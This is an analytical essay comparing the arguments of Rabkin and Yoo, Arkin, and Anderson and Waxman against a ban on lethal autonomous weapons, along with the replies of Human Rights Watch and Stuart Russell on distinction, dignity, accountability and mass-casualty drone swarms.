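# Jeremy Rabkin's place among opponents of a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

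## What do Rabkin and Yoo argue about autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A remotely piloted drone such as the American Predator is not autonomous, because a person watches the target and decides whether to fire, possibly from thousands of miles away. The legal scholar Heller (2023) notes that armed forces have long defended themselves with autonomous weapons like the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles on its own.

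Two rules matter most in the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that govern how wars are fought. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whether a machine could obey these rules became a public question in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*. In it, they demanded a binding international ban on developing, making or using autonomous weapons. A coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013.

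Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo, two American law professors, argued against a ban in 2017. Rabkin teaches at George Mason University and, according to the author note at the bookseller Ex Libris, spent over two decades in the government department at Cornell. Yoo teaches at Berkeley and served in George W. Bush's Justice Department. He wrote the "torture memos", in which he argued, according to KQED's *UC Law Professor John Yoo on Changing the Rules of War* (2017), that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation techniques might be legal. Their book covers cyber and space weapons as well as robots. They make the case for robots mostly in the fifth chapter, "The Rise of the Machines".

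### The case for robots

Rabkin and Yoo (2017), in *Striking Power*, start with the drone and draw most of their evidence from it. They write that for centuries weapons became less accurate as their range grew, from the English longbow, which could disable a man at 275 yards, to artillery that reached for miles and missiles that crossed continents. The drone combines long range with accuracy. It can follow a suspected Islamic State commander for weeks, long enough for analysts to confirm his identity and wait until he is away from bystanders. The operator can call off the attack if civilians turn up, which is impossible once a bomb is falling. Because a drone strike is more likely to hit its target, it can also use a smaller warhead.

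Rabkin and Yoo's best example is NATO's 78-day air campaign against Serbia in 1999. Critics claimed that NATO had barred its pilots from flying below 15,000 feet, to keep them clear of Serbian air defences, and that the height made the bombs less accurate and put civilians at greater risk. A drone has no pilot to lose, so a commander could send it in low to look at the target first, and accept the loss of some drones. This is a good argument because it doesn't depend only on better technology. A force that doesn't have to protect its own aircrew can take more risks to protect other people, though the commander decides whether it does. Rabkin and Yoo conclude that robots may even be "morally required".

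Rabkin and Yoo argue for going beyond drones to autonomous weapons because robots, unlike soldiers, don't get tired, panic or fear for their lives. They say robots also carry out orders without misunderstanding them, although bugs and viruses could make them malfunction. In their view, taking humans out of the firing decision "could elevate the humanity of combat". If engineers can program a robot to make fewer errors and do less collateral damage than a human fighter, they argue, commanders should choose the robot. Some critics hold that only a human being may decide to kill a human being. Rabkin and Yoo answer that anyone who might die in war has a greater interest in dying only on legitimate grounds than in having a person pull the trigger. Because somebody still orders the weapon into action, they would hold that commander responsible for what it does.

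The argument depends on whether autonomous weapons can discriminate better between fighters and civilians, and the weapons already in service do little to settle that. The chapter's examples are mostly defences against missiles and rockets (the Phalanx, the Patriot, Israel's Iron Dome), along with cruise missiles and land mines. An incoming missile is an unusually clear target. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child. Mines do show, as Rabkin and Yoo intend, that armies have accepted weapons with no human at the trigger, but they are weak evidence for better discrimination. Rabkin and Yoo offer only forecasts that machines will manage the harder task of telling a fighter from a farmer.

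Rabkin and Yoo also expect robots to end disputes sooner, or keep them from turning into wars. They see force as a kind of bargaining and argue that wars often come from miscalculation. Saddam Hussein, for example, seems to have assumed that nobody would fight over Kuwait. A state that can disable one radar station or one power line can show that it is serious without killing many people, and the other side has more chances to back down before full-scale fighting begins. At present the United States will not begin an air campaign without first destroying the enemy's air defences, which is itself a large and deadly attack. With cheap unmanned aircraft, it could skip that stage and directly attack the one target that matters.

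They therefore conclude that law should follow experience with a weapon, because states will not agree to limit a technology until they know what it does to war and to the balance of power. In *'Killer Robots' Can Make War Less Awful*, a reply to an August 2017 open letter from Elon Musk and other technology executives, Rabkin (2017) argues that a ban on military development would be almost impossible to verify, since the technology that drives a car can also drive a tank. He adds that a ban would throw away an American lead over authoritarian rivals and terrorists. The essay carries only Rabkin's name but uses "we" throughout, so it probably gives both men's view.

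### Two of their figures

Rabkin and Yoo support the claim about precision with a count of deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan. They cite "some estimates" that the strikes killed 158 civilians and 2,789 members of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or allied groups from 2006 to 2015, which makes civilians about 5.4% of the dead. Later in the chapter, they cite outside groups' count of over 3,000 suspected militants and over a thousand civilians killed in the Middle East and East Africa, which makes civilians roughly a quarter of the dead. The higher share does not refute the lower one, because the regions differ, but it is nearly five times as large. That gap is a reason not to rely heavily on the 5.4% figure, particularly since the result depends on who is counted as a militant.

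Even if the low figure is right, it reflects human decisions. Operators, some of them reportedly in Virginia and Nevada, chose when to fire. In the first reported strike, in Yemen in 2002, the operator was in Djibouti and commanders in Saudi Arabia oversaw the decision. If the strikes were a success, the people behind them had good cameras and time to think. Rabkin and Yoo expect armies to want autonomy especially where an enemy can cut the link to a remote controller, and there nobody could call off the strike. They also compare drones with the thousands of bombs that air forces would have dropped in the Second World War or Vietnam, which favors drones more than the obvious comparison today, a piloted aircraft with the same missile. Against piloted aircraft, they claim only that drones should match their accuracy and could possibly improve on it.

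The other figure comes from the road. Google's self-driving cars, Rabkin and Yoo write, had gone more than half a million miles without an accident, while Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year at a cost of 32,000 deaths. One number counts accidents and the other counts deaths, so the comparison needs some arithmetic before it means anything:

- 32,000 deaths in 3 trillion miles is about one death per 94 million miles.
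- At that rate, half a million miles of human driving would produce about 0.005 deaths.

A fleet of average human drivers would almost certainly have killed nobody over that distance either, so the record showed next to nothing about fatal accidents. By 2026 the evidence was much better. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven well over 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel and reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads. The guess about cars has therefore held up well, but it applies only partly to weapons, because the tank, unlike the car, will certainly face an enemy trying to fool it.

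### Would wars become easier to start?

Rabkin and Yoo put the most effort into answering the objection that robots are a problem because they make war safer, at least for the side that has them. Lawrence Korb, a security analyst, worries that robots will make people think, "Gee, warfare is easy." P.W. Singer of the Brookings Institution expects states with unmanned systems to become more likely to use force. Philip Alston, a United Nations human rights expert, objected that drones make it easier to kill without risk to a state's own forces. Christof Heyns, another UN expert, feared low-level fighting that drags on with few limits on where or when it happens.

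Rabkin and Yoo mainly reply that the critics confuse two bodies of rules, the *jus ad bellum*, which governs when a state may go to war, and the *jus in bello*, which governs how it may fight. They argue that it is better to win a just war quickly with good weapons, and that clumsier weapons would not make an unjust war just. They also argue that tanks, aircraft carriers and submarines made attack easier for whoever had them first, yet nobody thinks these weapons illegal for that reason. In the newspaper essay, Rabkin adds that leaders decide whether to go to war, whatever technology they have. George W. Bush and Barack Obama, for example, had roughly the same military and used it very differently. Robots might even restrain leaders. The United States now stations small groups of soldiers in some places as a "tripwire", whose deaths would draw it into a war. Machines could take the first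 blow instead and leave time to negotiate.

The legal distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer Korb and Singer, who are predicting how states will behave. Their prediction can be true whichever body of law it falls under. Rabkin and Yoo share it. They write that lower costs would make Western states more likely to intervene, and they count this as a benefit. They imagine drones striking the Hutu government's troops during the Rwandan genocide. They also suppose that Israeli and American leaders who had decided against bombing Iran's nuclear sites might go ahead with advanced drones, because no pilot could die, the attack would be more likely to succeed and it would put fewer civilians at risk. This is hard to reconcile with their essay's claim that technology has little to do with the choice to use force. If lower costs change decisions about Rwanda, they also change decisions elsewhere,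 including those of governments that Rabkin and Yoo like much less.

The remaining disagreement is about quantities. Total harm is the harm per attack multiplied by the number of attacks, and precision lowers only the first. If robots halve the deaths per strike and leaders order three times as many strikes, more people die. Rabkin and Yoo's own figures show 11 strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007 and 117 in 2010 alone. A new president and a changing war contributed to that rise, so it does not prove Singer right, though it is what one would expect if he were. Any harm from additional strikes must be weighed against the wars and massacres that early, limited force might have prevented, which nobody has counted.

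### The quarrel with Additional Protocol I

Rabkin and Yoo want the freedom to build robots and to use them on targets that most lawyers consider off limits. They object to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the protection of civilians in war and that the United States has not ratified. In their chapter on it, "How the Law of War Was Hijacked", they argue that newly independent states held the majority at the conference that wrote the treaty, soon after the American failure in Vietnam, and used that majority to shift the rules in their own favour. The treaty gave new protection to guerrillas and set new limits on air attack, which was mostly a Western way of fighting. It also protected civilian property for its own sake, whereas a 1956 Red Cross draft had emphasised civilian life and shielded houses and transport only because civilians were in them.

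Rabkin and Yoo propose separating the protection of civilian lives from that of civilian infrastructure again. They would keep the duty to spare lives, but they find the duty to spare power stations, airports and telephone exchanges "less compelling". They argue that an army should be free to attack civilian infrastructure if this takes less force and threatens fewer lives than attacking a military base. They would change the proportionality test accordingly. A commander would ask whether the military and civilian harm from an attack significantly outweighs its benefits in ending the war sooner and with less destruction, and would count pressure on the enemy's leaders among those benefits.

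Rabkin and Yoo say that states already attack civilian infrastructure to put pressure on an enemy, but justify the attacks on military grounds. They would rather governments admitted the purpose. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq destroyed nearly all of Iraq's electricity grid on the ground that the army could draw power from it. In 1999 NATO hit Serbian power stations, bridges and television towers, and the American general Michael Short later explained that he had wanted Belgrade's leading citizens to wake up without power or water and ask their president why.

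Rabkin and Yoo's argument from coercion requires weaker legal protection for civilian objects, but their argument from precision does not. They write that robots can be used to coerce an enemy only if states return to older understandings of the law, since the pressure comes from hitting things that civilians need. Someone who believes that drones and their successors spare civilians can still want every civilian object protected. It is also possible to oppose a ban without changing the existing rules. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) does so on the ground that distinction governs the uses of weapons and not the weapons themselves.

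The two halves of the book are in tension. Rabkin and Yoo argue that precise weapons would do less damage to the targets armies already attack, but expanding the list of targets would offset some of that reduction. Precision could equally justify stricter rules, since an army that can avoid hitting a power station no longer has an excuse for hitting it. Rabkin and Yoo briefly concede that tighter rules may suit an age of precise targeting, but they warn against assuming that today's humanitarians have better principles than the war leaders of the past.

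### What reviewers objected to

Vincent Vitkowsky, a New York lawyer who chaired the Federalist Society's practice group on international and national security law, wrote two sympathetic reviews of the book. In the Federalist Society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict* he called it groundbreaking, but he would not accept that cutting a city's electricity causes mere "inconvenience". Traffic lights fail and people crash, and ambulances arrive too late. While he was writing, hospitals in Texas were moving infants out of intensive care ahead of Hurricane Harvey, for fear that a power cut would stop their respirators. This is the proposal's weakest point, because Rabkin and Yoo defend attacks on infrastructure as the option that spares lives, and that defense is less convincing if the attacks cause deaths later and off camera.

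Vitkowsky (2017), writing for the website Lawfare in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, added that Rabkin and Yoo assume a precise strike has a precise political effect. He argued that the government that is struck may not see the strike as a measured signal, so an attack meant to show restraint could escalate into the war it was supposed to prevent. He also doubted that weapons which favour the attacker would make the world more stable once a weaker but technically capable adversary had them. He did not reject the weapons for either reason.

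Antonio Perez, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, was harsher. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, Perez (2019) complains that Rabkin and Yoo know too little about the technology and treat theoretical possibilities as "morally certain outcomes". His criticism fits the book's conclusions better than the pages before them. In the body of the fifth chapter, Rabkin and Yoo write that autonomous weapons "may" reduce errors and "could" make combat more humane. By the end, they write that new weapons technology "will" bring greater precision and reduce casualties, though they have added no new evidence. Perez prefers the approach of Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, who pairs the machine with a person who can judge whether an attack is worth the harm and stop it when circumstances change.

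Perez also uses history to answer the idea that law should wait for experience. When submarines appeared in the First World War, German lawyers argued that the old rules for capturing merchant ships did not bind a vessel that could not safely follow them. The British replied that every vessel, whatever its design, had to save passengers and crew before it sank a merchant ship. Perez puts Rabkin and Yoo on the German side. The comparison is unkind, but Rabkin and Yoo do have to choose whether existing duties apply to a new weapon from the start or only after a period of exemption. For robots, they mostly accept the existing duties where civilian lives are at stake and ask for the exemption where property is at stake.

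Perez's last worry is about democracy, because a government that fights with machines needs its citizens' consent less than one that fights with citizen soldiers. He calls this a Cassandra's tale and does not claim to prove it. Distinguishing *jus ad bellum* from *jus in bello* does not answer this version of the "easier wars" objection, since it concerns who gets to decide on war. A brief search found nothing that Rabkin has written or said about autonomous weapons since 2017.

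## How does their case differ from those of Arkin and of Anderson and Waxman?

Rabkin and Yoo ask for looser rules on what an army may attack. Ronald Arkin, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also oppose a ban, but they do not ask for this. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wants to build machines that obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. Anderson of American University and Waxman of Columbia, both law professors, think existing law can achieve what campaigners expect from a ban.

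### Arkin's case against soldiers

In his 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even with training, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle. He expects robots to do better, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It doesn't get angry or want revenge. It could carry radar that sees through walls, combine reports from many sources faster than a person can, and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit under stress of bending new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin notes may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

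Rabkin and Yoo make some of the same points about fear and fatigue, but Arkin brings more evidence about how soldiers behave. He relies heavily on a survey that an Army medical team carried out in Iraq in 2006. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. Among the results that Arkin quotes:

- 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.
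- 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.
- Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not say that they would.
- About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants themselves.

These numbers are bad, but most of them measure attitudes. Even the 10% is less grave than it sounds, because the survey counted theft, needless damage to property, and hitting or kicking as mistreatment (Wood, 2007, *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*). It didn't measure how many had unlawfully killed someone. The Army's acting surgeon general said that the troops who had these thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had done so.

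According to the Sun Journal, 62% of the soldiers and 66% of the Marines in the sample knew someone who had been seriously hurt or killed, or had a casualty on their own team. Troops who were very angry or had seen heavy combat were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. But training helps more than he allows. After unit leaders taught battlefield ethics to American soldiers, reports of needless damage to private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to about 59%.

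A bigger problem is that Arkin's best evidence of human misconduct comes from a kind of war in which he would not, for now, replace humans with robots. The evidence is from Iraq in 2006, which was a counterinsurgency. In his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate printed in Communications of the ACM, he recommends robots for high-intensity war between states but would keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians.

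### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposal for keeping a robot within the law is a piece of software that he calls an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It works in five steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes a lethal action, such as bombing a convoy.
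2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is inside the approved zone, or that it is close to a hospital.
3. It checks those statements against a list of prohibitions, which programmers have coded from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack, and the governor reports the reason.
4. It looks for a rule that requires an attack on this kind of target. If it finds none, the robot doesn't fire.
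5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least collateral damage while still destroying the target. It then checks the expected damage against a table. The least important targets justify no collateral damage, and the most important can justify a high level of it.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law, which doesn't require a soldier to have orders to attack before every lawful shot.

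Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because it classified the cemetery as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital, found one that spared both buildings, and let the attack go ahead even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

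The test showed that software can apply rules like these once it knows what it is looking at, but not that a robot can find that out. Arkin's group called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research, and it is the assumption that critics of autonomous weapons dispute. The simulation also made proportionality much easier to judge than it is in war. People had already scored the target's importance from 1 to 5, and the group described the permitted levels of damage as hypothetical. Nobody compared the governor's decisions with those of human pilots facing the same scenarios.

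In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls his work on a prototype "baby-steps" and says it is far from a system that an army could field. He thinks robots can eventually outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". Rabkin and Yoo sound much surer by the end of their book, though they had no comparable prototype.

### Why Arkin prefers a moratorium

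Arkin supports a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons, at least until states agree on what they are regulating and researchers find out whether the technology can save civilians. He thinks a ban would cut off the research before anyone knew the answer. He also accuses Human Rights Watch of inconsistency, because it had treated the use of precision-guided bombs in cities as a moral imperative but would prohibit robots before anyone had tested whether they offered the same benefit.

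After the moratorium, Arkin would allow only a "careful, graded introduction". The robots would clear rooms, counter snipers or guard a perimeter, alongside soldiers and with a human able to override them. He says he is "not averse to a ban" if the technology can't reduce civilian casualties. This is a real concession, but he would be hard to convince that the condition had been met. He writes that if AI researchers collectively declared that robots could never do better than soldiers even in narrow settings, he would take them to mean that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable. That doesn't follow, because a machine could be excellent at many things and still be bad at recognising a surrender, or easy for an enemy to fool.

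Arkin's position also has an enforcement problem. He says a ban "seems unenforceable even if enacted" and compares it to the Pope's ban on the crossbow in 1139. Yet he backed Christof Heyns, the UN expert who called for national moratoria in 2013, and a temporary halt to development would be about as hard to police as a ban. Anderson and Waxman raised this objection to Heyns's proposal that year in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, arguing that a moratorium would have much the same trouble as a ban in separating autonomous weapons from highly automated ones. They also expected it to attract the states with the least invested in the technology.

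Arkin's preference for a pause gave him common ground with supporters of a ban. In 2019 he joined Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, and several other experts in writing *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. They agreed that autonomous weapons raise legal, ethical and strategic problems, but also that AI could bring the humanitarian benefit Arkin describes, by improving compliance with the laws of war and reducing harm to noncombatants. They proposed, among other measures, a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons aimed at people, with room for exceptions.

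### Anderson and Waxman's alternative to a treaty

In their 2013 Hoover Institution essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomy will arrive in small steps. They imagine an armed robot scouting ahead of infantry in a town. At first it spots enemy weapons and a soldier decides whether to shoot. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Later it needs permission to fire only when predicted civilian harm exceeds a set level. Then the enemy jams the radio link, so the designers make the robot work without one. Treaty drafters would have to say which of these versions was the first illegal one.

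By itself this isn't a strong reason against a treaty, since speed limits also draw a somewhat arbitrary line across a continuum and are still useful. But a police officer can measure a car's speed from the roadside, whereas an inspector may not be able to tell what a weapon will do without its operator. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who has long supported a ban, concedes this in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that a few lines of code may separate a lethal robot from a harmless one, and that the owner could remove them before an inspection or add them afterwards. Wallach would start from the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about humans, and settle the borderline cases later.

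Anderson and Waxman have two other objections to a ban. The states most likely to misuse the weapons would ignore it, and would then face opponents who had given up the technology. A ban could also lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons turned out to be better than the alternatives at distinguishing civilians from combatants, and a ban on development would stop the research needed to find out. They think it quite possible that machines will never meet the law's requirements, but see no basis for assuming so in advance.

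Their alternative begins with a legal review of each new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers would ask whether an autonomous weapon can be aimed at a specific target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and where it could lawfully operate. The same machine might fail review for use in street fighting but pass for use against submarines. Early autonomous weapons could follow a crude rule, such as never firing when a person is within a certain distance of the target. The United States would then publish its standards, work out common ones with its allies, and perhaps eventually use them to control exports.

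Rabkin and Yoo object to the treaty that Anderson and Waxman use as the framework for regulating robots. Anderson and Waxman think the United States, which never ratified the treaty, very likely accepts the provisions they rely on as customary law.

Rabkin and Yoo also differ from Anderson and Waxman on timing, because they want law to follow experience with a weapon. Anderson and Waxman call the wait-and-see view "shortsighted and faulty", since engineers settle a design early and a lawyer consulted late may end up making excuses for it. In The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, they add that the United States should not "heedlessly rush" to develop autonomous weapons.

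The weakness of national review is that each state judges its own weapons, mostly in secret. Anderson and Waxman want more openness but admit that the United States couldn't publish its detailed test results. Their complaint that the worst offenders would ignore a ban also applies to the standards they propose. They expect somebody, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia", to sell a robot that shoots at whoever is firing a weapon, without regard for bystanders. Shared standards would make selling it more diplomatically damaging, but so would a treaty. The main advantage of their approach is that law-abiding states could keep developing defences against such a robot.

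On responsibility, Anderson and Waxman are the most permissive of the three. Arkin insists that a human must always answer for what the weapon does, and Rabkin and Yoo would hold the commander responsible. Anderson and Waxman say that individuals will still be answerable in some cases for grossly improper design or deployment, but they would not give up a real reduction in harm just to guarantee that an individual can be blamed. They would rely more on the responsibility of the state or armed group as a whole.

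In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) still described the choice much as they had before, as one between regulation under the existing law of armed conflict and a pre-emptive ban. Writing alone, Anderson (2017) asked why states were in a hurry to make a treaty about "merely hypothetical" weapons when they showed little appetite for one on cyber-weapons, which were already in use and spreading. The question is fair as a matter of priorities but awkward for Anderson, whose 2013 essay with Waxman listed several defensive autonomous weapons already in service and urged governments to act before designs and opinions hardened.

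States began annual UN talks in 2014, and according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), they were due to vote at the end of 2026 on whether to continue the current effort. This slow pace fits the 2013 forecast that agreement would be hard to reach, but it doesn't show whether the definitions or the great powers' reluctance mattered more.

### One power station, three answers

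| | Main reason against a ban | Existing law | Restrictions accepted | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabkin and Yoo | It would give up precise weapons and an American lead | Keep the protection of civilian lives, loosen that of civilian property | Duty to spare civilian lives; commander responsible | Experience of what the weapons do in war |
| Arkin | It would end research that could save civilians | Seems adequate; build machines that obey it | Moratorium first, then narrow missions alongside soldiers | Proof that robots can't reduce civilian casualties |
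| Anderson and Waxman | It would be hard to define and enforce, and could forfeit humanitarian gains | Adequate if states adapt and apply it | Legal review of each weapon; limits on where it may operate | No stated condition for a ban; a failed review would stop the particular weapon |

Suppose an autonomous drone flies to a city's power station at night, confirms that nobody is there and destroys the transformers. The attack kills nobody directly, but the city loses its electricity.

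Arkin's governor would first need information about what the station is for. If it supplies only civilians, a properly coded rule against attacking civilian objects should block the strike. If the enemy's army depends on it and the mission's rules call for its destruction, the governor would then estimate the damage. The prototype did this by drawing circles around the point of impact to cover the areas where the weapon might hurt people or damage buildings. The circles around an empty power station could contain almost nobody, so the governor would probably allow the strike. A hospital five miles away with a failing generator would be outside them. Engineers could add a model of the electricity grid, but somebody would still have to decide how many of the later deaths to count.

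Anderson and Waxman would also ask whether the station serves the army. The drone itself would be a fairly easy case for their reviewers, because striking a fixed, empty target takes little of the judgment that makes street fighting difficult. Before the mission, the attacker's lawyers would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, presumably including the hospital's patients, against the military gain. If the station had no military use and the attacker only wanted the residents to pressure their government, the strike would be illegal, and Anderson and Waxman propose no change to that rule.

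Rabkin and Yoo could approve that last strike. They would count the pressure on the government as a benefit and compare the attack with a bloodier one on a military base. Neither their answer nor Anderson and Waxman's would change if a pilot flew the aircraft. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not save the power station, and an army without robots could accept Rabkin and Yoo's proposal about civilian property in full.

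## What do Human Rights Watch and Stuart Russell answer?

Human Rights Watch and Stuart Russell both want a ban, but they fear different things. Human Rights Watch is concerned with individual attacks. It expects the machine to pick the wrong person, objects to a machine picking anyone, and doubts that a court could punish anybody for the death. Russell worries that one person could launch a million attacks at once. Sceptics of a ban have mostly responded to Human Rights Watch.

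### Telling soldiers from civilians

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch claimed that fully autonomous weapons could not sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians, especially in today's wars. One of its examples was a child playing with a toy gun. Proportionality is harder still, because it requires judging how much a military gain is worth, which no sensor can measure. In 2020 Human Rights Watch argued more generally that people wrote the laws of war for other people to follow, and that no programmer can turn them into code.

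Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict who taught at the US Naval War College, replied to *Losing Humanity* within three months. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from the unlawful use of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that becomes unlawful to use when the target is a civilian. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can aim it at a specific military target. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but they weren't unlawful in themselves, because Iraq could have used them against troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a robot that can't tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert where there are no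 civilians.

Schmitt also thinks Human Rights Watch asks more of machines than of people. Fighters have fooled human enemies for centuries by posing as civilians. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close pass to look at two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Aboard the Vincennes, the computers correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

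Schmitt is right about the law, because a single lawful use is enough to refute the claim that every autonomous weapon is already illegal. But this matters less than he thinks, because governments often write weapons treaties to prohibit things that the general law allows. An anti-personnel mine can be used lawfully in an empty desert, but most countries have banned such mines because armies also laid them where civilians walk. Similarly, an army that buys a robot for the desert may be tempted to use it when the war moves into a town.

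The other common reply is to make the machine cautious. In Reason's *Killer Robots* (2016), Ronald Bailey suggests that designers could handle proportionality with a simple rule that the machine doesn't attack when in doubt. That would work well against ships and tanks, but in a city it would give the enemy a reason to keep civilians close by, and the army would then have a reason to loosen the rule.

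Human Rights Watch was making a forecast when it said what autonomous weapons "cannot" do, as was Arkin when he said what they could "eventually" do. Human Rights Watch's forecast looks weaker as machines get better at visual recognition. Russell himself came to regard the campaign's focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake.

### Dignity

In 2016 Human Rights Watch also argued that killer robots would "deprive people of their inherent dignity", because a machine, unlike a soldier, can't understand what a life is worth and weigh that before firing. Better sensors would not answer this objection. Some people in the arms business and the military agree with it. Roger Carr, chairman of the weapons maker BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide whether to fire. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, told Congress in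 2017 that he didn't think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

Rabkin and Yoo reply that people have a greater interest in not being killed wrongly than in being killed by a human. Schmitt's examples add a second difficulty. Pilots routinely fire at targets beyond visual range, and a gun crew shelling a map reference doesn't think about the worth of anyone there. If dignity requires such thought, much killing in modern war already violates it, yet Human Rights Watch doesn't want to ban artillery. It could answer that the gun crew at least chose that place at that moment. That difference is real but small, since somebody also chooses where and when to release the robot.

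Human Rights Watch makes the argument in a more practical form, pointing out that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people and that a dictator with robots would not have to worry about this. Arkin counts the absence of emotion as a gain because it removes anger and revenge, but it also removes compassion. That may be a net benefit in a disciplined army, though it is very bad for civilians whose government has ordered a massacre, and greater accuracy would make it worse.

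### Who answers for the dead?

Human Rights Watch also warns of an accountability gap, in which nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. According to Vitkowsky's Federalist Society review, Rabkin and Yoo reply that algorithms may choose the targets but humans decide to deploy the weapon, so command responsibility applies as usual. In his newspaper essay, Rabkin adds that the weapon's targets, missions and operating procedures will all come from people.

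Under command responsibility, however, a court can convict a commander who knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch thinks this doctrine doesn't fit machines. A war crime requires a guilty mind, which a robot doesn't have, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for, according to an article published by Rethinking SLIC. The commander may also have had no warning, because complex software is hard to predict, and punishing a robot wouldn't deter anyone.

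Rabkin and Yoo rely on the wrong doctrine, but they don't need it for the worst cases. A commander who orders a robot to kill villagers is directly guilty, just as if he had used a bomb. So is one who releases it in a crowded market knowing that it can't recognise civilians. The difficult case is a well-tested robot on a sensible mission that kills a family for a reason nobody foresaw, but the law often convicts nobody when a soldier makes a similar honest mistake.

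That leaves carelessness, such as a programmer skipping a test or an officer ignoring the manual. War crimes law mostly requires intent or knowledge, so careless people can escape it, and an autonomous weapon gives more people the chance to be careless. Peter Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, would extend command responsibility to machines and put autonomous weapons under a separate command, whose officers would have to understand the weapons' limits. His proposal would close much of the gap, but governments would have to adopt it, whereas Rabkin and Yoo argue as if existing law were enough.

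Rabkin also points out that courts hold manufacturers liable for faulty cars and appliances. This comparison is weak because a family in a foreign war zone can rarely sue the American military or its contractors over a death in combat.

### Russell's million drones

Russell explains his own argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). Without a human on board or at the controls, a weapon can be much smaller and cheaper than a tank or an attack helicopter. Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. A million remotely piloted drones would need about a million pilots, whom an attacker would have to recruit, train and keep obedient, while autonomous drones need only somebody to launch them. Russell concludes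 that autonomous drones would become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction.

Russell says that an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can always send three. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a defence that stops one drone might stop all three, so the real failure rate would probably be higher.

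The argument holds even if every drone is perfectly accurate. A million three-gram charges contain three tonnes of explosive, about as much as seven of the US Air Force's 2,000-pound bombs. Accuracy makes this small amount so deadly, because a million drones that each found a person might kill a million people, which seven bombs could not do. Russell's example is a swarm programmed to kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group. Perfectly accurate drones would carry out that order in full. Rabkin and Yoo's argument about precision rests on the assumption that whoever gives the orders wants to spare civilians.

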